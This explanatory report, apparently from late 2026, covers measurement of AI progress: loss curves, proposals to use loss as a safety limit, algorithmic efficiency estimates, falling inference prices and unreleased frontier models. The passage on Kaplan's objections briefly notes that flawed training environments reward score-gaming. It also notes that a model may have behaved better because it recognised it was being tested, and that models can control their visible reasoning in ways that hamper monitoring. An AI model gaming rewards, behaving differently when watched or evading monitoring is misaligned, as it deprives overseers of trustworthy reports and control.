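If gw is right, the steep fall in loss is partly catch-up, and a longer baseline better reflects the underlying pace. From GPT-4 to Astra, the loss fell by about 0.041 a year, less than twice the pace before the bend. Anthropic's steadier curve fits this explanation, since a company that kept improving its base models would have less catching up to do. gw offered this explanation as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to know it was true.

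Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own METR Capability Index, so the steep fall in OpenAI's loss does not show that AI as a whole began improving seven times faster. The highest score on Epoch's index rose more in the year to August 2025, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, than in the following year, which included the first months of the steep fall.

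Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5. Models differ not only in how well they predict single tokens but also in how well they use many tokens in a row to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so getting better at the second skill can raise scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, with total capability rising fairly steadily. Techkoll notes that METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

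### Doubts about the measurements

Changing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can change a model's loss without changing its ability. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that models of equal capacity can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. A larger vocabulary lets the tokenizer divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens. The model then spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer predictions, so its loss per token rises.

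OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer divides OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 with the old tokenizer, a gain of about 0.05 over GPT-4 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected chart would hide progress in pretraining during 2023 and early 2024, and the claim that pretraining had plateaued would be weaker than it looks.

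The same problem is unlikely to explain the fall in 2026. A new tokenizer alone could lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 only if it divided the same code into 19% more tokens, which would make the model more expensive to run. Companies can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its test set was small. This affects comparisons between models less than it affects the measured loss of any one model, because a difficult passage raises the loss of every model. A difference as small as the one between 0.904 and 0.902 could still be noise. A sample of one company's code also may not represent other kinds of text. If newer training data contained more code in a similar style, the loss could fall faster on this sample than elsewhere. Ivanov's result for open-weight models hardly changed when the test text was code,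 web pages or a mixture of training data, but the same may not be true of OpenAI's models.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase thought this unlikely but possible. There is some independent evidence that the lower losses reflect real ability. 机器之心 reports that, as loss fell, OpenAI's models could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's loss also fell during 2026, on different data. Neither finding confirms that OpenAI's progress changed pace as suddenly as the chart suggests.

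### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki published the curve partly to persuade other companies to adopt loss as a common measure. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be meant to keep companies from building systems that they later discover they cannot control.

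机器之心 lists four advantages that Pachocki sees in using loss this way. Loss summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky. Lorica agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

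Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.902 and 0.876 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum. A high loss is only weak evidence that a model is incapable, because post-training may have improved it.

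Kaplan also worries that once companies reached the limit, they could train smaller base models and rely on heavier reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that they could use the time to find better training methods. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. A flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

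As evidence that better pretraining may be safer, Kaplan compared four models that had gone through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better. From the weakest base model to the strongest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

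Pachocki's side can reply that a model is harder to monitor if it can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this danger is real and that one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5.1, was better than earlier ones at controlling its visible reasoning on request. But he expects better pretraining to also improve the models that watch for bad behavior. Four audit scores are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

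The remaining objection to future claims of a plateau is that a company that wants to stay under a limit can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, train the model partly on other objectives, or neglect the format of the test text. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished model after reinforcement learning. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

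Under such a limit, a flat loss curve would be much weaker evidence than it is today that pretraining had stalled. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, with access similar to employees', so that they can test the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting such evaluators.

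## Efficiency gains that published research does not explain

A company can improve its models by using more computation in training or by using computation more efficiently. Skeptics sometimes say that little besides the amount of computation has improved since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that companies have increased the computation behind leading language models fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows more than 15,000-fold in six years. Leading companies also publish few of their methods, so someone who reads only published papers could easily believe that methods have not improved.

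### Holding capability fixed

Researchers can test the claim by tracking how much computation developers need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. They count computation in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If the number of operations needed keeps falling, something other than scale has improved.

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR later tested AI agents, is an unusually clean example because nobody can win by adding hardware. Contestants must all reach the same loss on the same text with the same eight chips. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under three minutes by August 2025, about a 15-fold gain. This refutes the claim as literally stated, but only for one very small model.

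Nobody holds such contests for the largest models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate its efficiency gain. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. It knows how much its 2025 methods improve with more computation, so it can calculate that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The new methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company compared both sets of methods at the 2025 scale, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain, because some methods help more in larger training runs.

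### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate of how fast language-model methods improve comes from Ho and other researchers, who in 2024 analyzed more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that related each model's loss to its size, the amount of training text and the year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Their data end before the first reasoning models and measure only text prediction, so they don't show how fast methods are improving now.

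In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind this trend. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations described in the literature multiplied that by less than 10, for a total gain under 100-fold. But earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

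The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with the amount of computation. Including that growth let them account for an almost 7,000-fold efficiency gain.

This result partly supports the skeptics. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. The usual method would report a tenfold gain from better algorithms even if nobody had invented anything in between. Some of the measured progress since 2017 therefore comes from the transformer's advantage growing with scale.

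Small experiments can also miss real gains. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers who could afford only the smaller run would report almost no improvement.

Byrnes, who says he is not remotely an expert on the topic, estimates that changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. He attributes a two- to threefold gain to mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps twofold to further tricks. Engineers can also fit their programs more closely to their chips, but these gains are limited because no program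 can use more than 100% of a chip. Byrnes treats better data and reinforcement learning separately and considers both important.

Byrnes therefore doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025. Seven years at that rate would make training 16,000 times as efficient. Some readers replied that Amodei meant only the current rate, but Byrnes thought the implied total would still be at least 3,000-fold. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, while an outsider would see only that it had more chips and used them as well as before.

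Even Byrnes's account allows for large gains that do not come from scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Training a model with the program nanochat now costs $73, about 600 times less, and the model matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. Byrnes attributes about sixfold of that reduction to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold gain. His rough guess is that better data contributed 8-fold, better learning methods 5-fold and optimization for the hardware 2.5-fold.

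An experiment supports the idea that data mattered most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data brought a 12-fold efficiency gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold.

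Those runs were tiny by industry standards, using a ten-millionth of the computation in a run of 10²⁶ operations. Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit.

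Estimates of "catch-up" progress are much higher. They measure how quickly the minimum computation known to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches that score. In one analysis, the median yearly gain across score levels was about 16-fold and the mean was 58-fold. Gains at individual levels ranged from almost none to more than 19,000-fold. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. A critic argued that such figures are too high because developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. The critic still agreed that an older estimate of threefold was too low.

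The table converts the estimates to yearly rates.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning methods only, since 2018 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes for small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| nanochat | Cost of matching GPT-2, without the fall in hardware prices | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
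| Amodei's guess | Training at leading companies in 2025 | 4-fold |
| Catch-up analysis | Scores that another model had already reached | 16- to 58-fold |

The estimates disagree in large part because they count different things. A developer catching up to the leader can learn from the leader's published methods and train on the outputs of its models, neither of which helps the leader.

### What the unexplained part contains

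Researchers usually subtract what they can explain by computation and known methods from a model's total improvement. People often treat all of the remainder, called the residual, as algorithmic progress. The residual may include secret methods, but also better data, training on other models' outputs, and measurement errors such as those caused by weak baselines.

The residual also depends heavily on guesses about how much computation a company used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability once required 10²⁷ operations, and that a company releases a new model that has it. An outsider who believes the company used 5 × 10²⁶ operations will infer a twofold efficiency gain. If the company really used 8 × 10²⁵, the gain is 12.5-fold.

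Suppose published methods account for a twofold gain. The outsider would conclude that published research explains everything, although a gain of more than sixfold remains unexplained. The outsider could not detect this mistake by examining the model or its scores.

An outsider can also overestimate the gain by overlooking computation spent on other models. Suppose the company first spent 6 × 10²⁶ operations training a larger model, then used that model's answers to teach the new one. The two runs together took 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the gain is only about 1.5-fold if all of them are counted toward the new model. If the company also used the larger model to teach several others, or sold access to it, a fair estimate would be between 1.5-fold and 12.5-fold.

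### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had taken far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of post-training.

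Anthropic had earlier corrected the business professor Ethan Mollick after he wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The company told him that it did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Mollick's account.

The new disclosure quickly changed at least one outside estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about training runs, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a reply to backslashN, he halved the number of chips and cut the operations to about a quarter. He cut the operations by more because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which the chips process about half as fast as 8-bit ones. If his new estimate is right, Anthropic reached the same capabilities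 with about a quarter of the computation, so its methods are about four times as efficient as his old figures implied.

But Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ operations for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. McCandlish also gave only an upper limit, not a number for each model, so outsiders can't calculate how fast efficiency improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already below 10²⁶ in early 2025. Anthropic might have made its later models much better with almost no extra computation, or increased the computation several-fold and still stayed below the limit.

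The disclosure doesn't cover other companies either. McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know their figures but believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but McCandlish was arguing for a stricter legal threshold that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the statement more credible.

Kaplan made a stronger claim the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains, and that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He added that computation may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A skeptic could therefore reply that scale matters as much as ever,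 but now in the research behind a model rather than in its final training run. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this.

The uncertainty has legal consequences because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips would also miss dangerous models. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

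### The same score for less money

A new model that only equals last year's score can be a large improvement if it costs much less to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the cost of scoring 75% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond at two points in time. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could do it for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. A chart of the best scores would not show this improvement.

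*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall in this example at roughly 725-fold. That is far larger than is typical, since a price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 47-fold in 18 months.

Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so a falling price does not directly measure improvement in methods. A second 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they tried to remove the effects of competition and hardware, the remaining decline was about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks most of that comes from distillation, in which developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

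Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by measuring the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. Zhu combined list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 with estimates of each model's capability. For constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or about 1.7-fold, compared with Roodman's 13-fold. Zhu did not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Roodman's estimate.

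Zhu's results also show how a customer could miss the decline. The price of any one model fell only about 7% a year, and half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheaper or more capable models arrived. A customer who never switched models would have noticed almost none of it, and one who started watching in January 2026 would have seen no decline by July, although the uncertainty is large enough that prices could have fallen by up to 17% in that period.

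### When cheaper counts as better

A lower price is an improvement for people who could not afford the older model. A model as capable as GPT-4.5 but much cheaper would have given ZeroPath something new to test, even if the best benchmark scores had not changed.

Lower prices can also raise the success rate when users can recognize a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the price falls 13-fold. A user can now make 13 attempts for the old price of one, with a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. This works for computer-checked proofs and programs with good tests. It doesn't work if the user can't tell which answer is right, or if the model makes the same mistake every time.

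Cutting the agent's price changes little when people's time is the main expense. The researcher who spends 40 minutes explaining and checking each three-hour task would still spend 40 minutes if the agent were free.

A cheaper model with the same benchmark score may also be worse at other work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an artifact of the benchmarks.

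A developer that makes training more efficient can build a more capable model instead of saving money. If its new methods need a third of the computation, it can train on its existing chips as if it had three times as many. Customers will see the improvement only if the developer releases the model.

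## Models kept from the public in 2026

AI companies sometimes don't sell their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic described one such model at length, and in November and December OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for four more. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate how far the unsold models were ahead of the ones customers could buy. It is harder to know what to infer about a company that has announced nothing.

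### Claude Mythos Preview and the 72% figure

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. According to Anthropic, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited number of organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

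Few other people could check these claims. One critic suggested that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, might be building excitement for a model that wasn't ready.

The most quoted result came from Anthropic's test on the Firefox 147 web browser. Anthropic took 50 kinds of crash in part of the browser and gave each model five attempts to turn each kind into full control of the program. The test left out some of the browser's usual defenses. Mythos Preview succeeded on 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

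The same critic pointed out that nearly all of the successes used the same two bugs, which the browser's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%. The system card confirms that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whatever crash the model started from, and that Anthropic repeated the test without them.

The 250 attempts were therefore much less varied than they look. Two bugs could give a model nearly all its points, much as misreading one passage in the reading test could make it miss ten questions. The 72% is a poor guide to how often Mythos Preview could exploit a typical flaw. If the second test also had 250 attempts, the model succeeded in only 11.

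Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models in the second test, so that test doesn't show that it had barely improved. Overall, it gained full control through four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 did so through only one, and unreliably. Choosing the most promising bugs was also part of the task, as it would be for a real attacker.

The 4.4% may also understate the model's skill, because some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit. The designers of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

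Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly did better after the two bugs were removed. Anthropic read a few transcripts and guessed that the model had recognized these bugs as promising and spent its attempts on them without success, then explored the other bugs more thoroughly once they were gone. A model's score on this test therefore depends a lot on which bugs the browser happens to contain.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the older model's score. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws that models must reproduce from a description, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. It later revised the older model's score to 74%, which reduced the gain from 16 points to 9.

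### How outsiders judged the jump

Early press reactions were alarmed, and later ones were skeptical. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs in outside tests. A week later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a more measured mood among security specialists. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom the critic had accused of hype, put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

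The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies that could test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where models were already improving rapidly. The gain was clearest in simulated multi-step attacks. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

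In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, which mostly test exploiting known flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), with a score the trend line would not have reached until about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

According to the review, earlier comparisons had put the two models level partly because some testers used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger April version. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which made them too easy to show the difference. The skeptics' measurements were correct for the versions and tests they used.

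It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because no unsaturated public benchmark measures that skill. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. If an old model finds one flaw for every $1,000, raising the budget from $1 million to $3.6 million raises the count from 1,000 to 3,600 without any improvement in the model.

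Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at this work. A start-up called AISLE found that even small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better than in finding more flaws. For a company like ZeroPath, whose customers had more reported flaws than they could fix, that could be a significant improvement even if the model found no additional flaws.

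People also disagreed about whether the model broke the trend. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it did not, after accounting for its larger size and the time since the previous model, and considered the renewed ability to build larger models the real break. On this view, a skeptic could be right that Anthropic's methods had not suddenly improved but wrong about how capable its models would be.

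### What the public releases showed that spring

Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next public model after the announcement, was a much smaller advance than the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared both with the trend of its best models up to Opus 4.6, which had gained about 13.6 points a year on AECI. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, which at that rate put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, or about one month ahead, which is within the usual error, so someone who followed only the public releases would have seen no change of pace.

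In June, 15 weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Outsiders could then test much of what Anthropic had claimed. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 a record score of 162.5 on the public version of the index. That counts against the suspicion that the April announcement was mainly marketing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on this index and Mythos Preview scores 162.5, a difference well within the error of the scores. Anthropic may have had a larger lead in hacking, which the index was not built to measure, but its lead in general ability was small or short-lived.

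### Three unreleased models at Anthropic

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, included three models the company had not released. 机器之心 lists their AECI scores as 175.8 for August, 181.8 for September and 186.3 for November. Kaplan confirmed that the November model, which had the lowest loss, was the strongest Anthropic was using internally. The best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

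Converting the gaps into months requires a yearly rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses 29 points a year, the recent slope in METR's chart of AECI scores. The table applies that rate to the best model Anthropic had released by the end of each month. September has two values because 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to that month, but Anthropic announced it in November.

| Month in 2026 | Internal model | Best released model | Lead in points | Lead in months |
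|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | Fable 5.1, 174.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| September | 181.8 | Fable 5.2, 179.4 (or Opus 5.5, 177.4) | 2.4 (or 4.4) | 1.0 (or 1.8) |
| November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The November model's lead in months depends a lot on the assumed rate of improvement. At the rate before Mythos Preview, 13.6 points a year, the lead would be about six months. Anthropic's released models improved by 9.5 points between June and November, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, the lead would be 3.6 months. If Fable 5.2 dates from September, it would be about two months.

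Another comparison, which does not require a trend, is how long Anthropic took to release a model that matched an internal one. Opus 5.5 passed the August internal model's score in September, about a month later. Anthropic had released nothing that matched the September internal model by December 4, more than two months later. Changing the scale would not affect either lag, although errors in the scores could.

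The loss figures provide another check on the AECI estimate. Anthropic's internal November model had a loss of 0.225, which was 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237. Anthropic's lowest loss fell by 0.025 in the about seven months between Mythos Preview in April and the November model. At that pace, a gap of 0.012 equals 3.4 months of progress, close to the AECI estimate. Using only released models gives a slower pace and a longer lead of roughly five to seven months.

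Most of these estimates are between three and seven months. All of them rely on Anthropic's own measurements, and its AECI scores already had large errors at the top of the scale in April, when the company had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have dated an internal model from the end of training, when the model still needed months of testing. If so, a three-month lead would be little more than the normal wait before a release. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

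### OpenAI's unreleased model

OpenAI's chart of November 22 also included a model that the company had not released. Its loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released earlier that month. This gap of 0.029 means the unreleased model would give the correct text of a typical 100-token passage about 18 times the probability that Astra would.

The internal model was 2.2 months ahead at the pace of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's released models since February. It was more than eight months ahead at the average pace from GPT-4 to Astra, and 16 months ahead at the slow pace before February. The shortest estimate is the most relevant for predicting when OpenAI might sell something as good. The longest would be appropriate only if the recent burst of progress were about to end.

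Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much capability this lead represents. Kaplan had no AECI score for the model, and OpenAI's own history shows that such leads are only loosely related to capability. The model might not yet have had the reinforcement learning that would make it useful.

### What silence shows

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish these figures, but most companies publish nothing comparable. Some people assume that a company with something better would have announced it, while others treat silence as a sign of secret progress.

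Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a large advance it has not announced. Before updating on the silence, the outsider also has to estimate how likely the company would be to announce such an advance if it had one. Let *p* be the first probability and *a* the second. If companies never announce advances they don't have, then Bayes' rule gives:

P(advance, given silence) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *p*)

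If 30 of 100 companies in this position had an advance, and each had a 20% chance of announcing it, six would announce and 24 would stay silent. The 70 companies without an advance would also be silent, so 24 of the 94 silent companies, or about 26%, would have an advance. If the chance of announcing were 90%, only three companies with an advance would stay silent, and the share would fall to 3 of 73, or about 4%.

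Under these assumptions, silence always lowers the probability of a hidden advance, but it may do so by so little that an outsider should hardly change their mind. Most of the disagreement is about the value of *a*.

The assumption that nobody makes false announcements is strong. Suppose companies with an advance announce it 20% of the time, and companies without one falsely claim one 10% of the time. Silence would then lower the probability of an advance only from 30% to 28%, and an announcement would raise it only to 46%.

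A false announcement can be an honest mistake. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

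Executives also hint at progress without giving figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that, at the release of GPT-5.5, Pachocki told journalists to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". This prediction was easy to make and set no deadline, so it was weak evidence at the time. OpenAI's loss figures later supported it, although the capability indices showed no matching acceleration.

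### Why a company might say nothing

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company's silence about what it knows can be bad news. Suppose companies hold advances worth anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and investors pay a silent company the average value of all silent companies' advances.

If every company stayed silent, investors would pay 50. Any company whose advance was worth more than 50 would gain by revealing it. Investors would then know that the silent companies were worth between 0 and 50, and would pay only 25. Companies worth more than 25 would then reveal their advances too, and this would continue until only a company with nothing worth revealing stayed silent.

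The argument holds only if revealing an advance costs nothing, outsiders can verify the claim, and everyone knows the company has the information. Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in 1983. If revealing an advance costs 10, a company whose advance is worth exactly 20 gains nothing by revealing it. It would have 10 left after the cost, which is also the average for the silent companies, whose advances are worth between 0 and 20. With a cost of 30, every company whose advance is worth less than 60 stays silent, and with a cost above 50, all companies do.

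Ronald Dye dropped the third condition in 1985. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a company doesn't know what its research is worth and can't prove that it doesn't know. Investors can't tell such a company from one hiding bad news, so they will pay about 33 for a silent company. A company that knows it is worth less than 33 will therefore say nothing.

Dye's reasoning applies well to AI companies because outsiders often don't know whether a training run has finished or how the model performed in tests. A company that hasn't announced a better model may have failed to build one, or may still be training one.

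Verrecchia's reasoning applies most strongly to methods, because a competitor can copy a method after reading about it. Anthropic, for example, published Mythos Preview's scores on many benchmarks but withheld the details of the research advances behind the model's gains, calling them "research-sensitive". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

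In Verrecchia's model, revealing an advance costs every company the same amount, so companies reveal the most valuable advances first. For a training method, the cost probably grows with the value, because rivals gain more by copying a better method. If revealing a method destroyed 60% of its value to the company, even the company with a method worth 100 would keep only 40, less than the 50 it gets when everyone is silent. No company would reveal anything, so silence would be no evidence about who had the best methods.

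Publishing a finished product's high score attracts customers, investors and staff without explaining how the company achieved it. If a company has a much better model ready to sell, it will very probably advertise it, so an *a* of nine in ten is plausible. For a new training method, an *a* of one in five may be too high. A year without announcements is therefore good evidence that a company was not holding back a large, finished improvement it could profitably sell, but poor evidence that its researchers had found no better methods.

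Internal models' scores fall somewhere between the two. Publishing them may impress investors, but customers might put off buying the current model, and governments might take more interest. Competitors also learn what is possible, though Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for publishing its losses despite the real harm to itself.

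Safety concerns can lead a company either to announce an unreleased model or to keep it secret. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market because it worried about hacking, but that worry also gave it a reason to announce the model, since software makers had to know what was coming. A company that worried mainly about theft or imitation might say nothing about a similar model.

### How far hidden progress can explain a disappointing release

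If someone can answer every disappointing release by saying that the company has something better in private, no evidence could support the claim that AI has stopped improving. Anyone who appeals to hidden progress should therefore say how large the advance is and when it should become visible.

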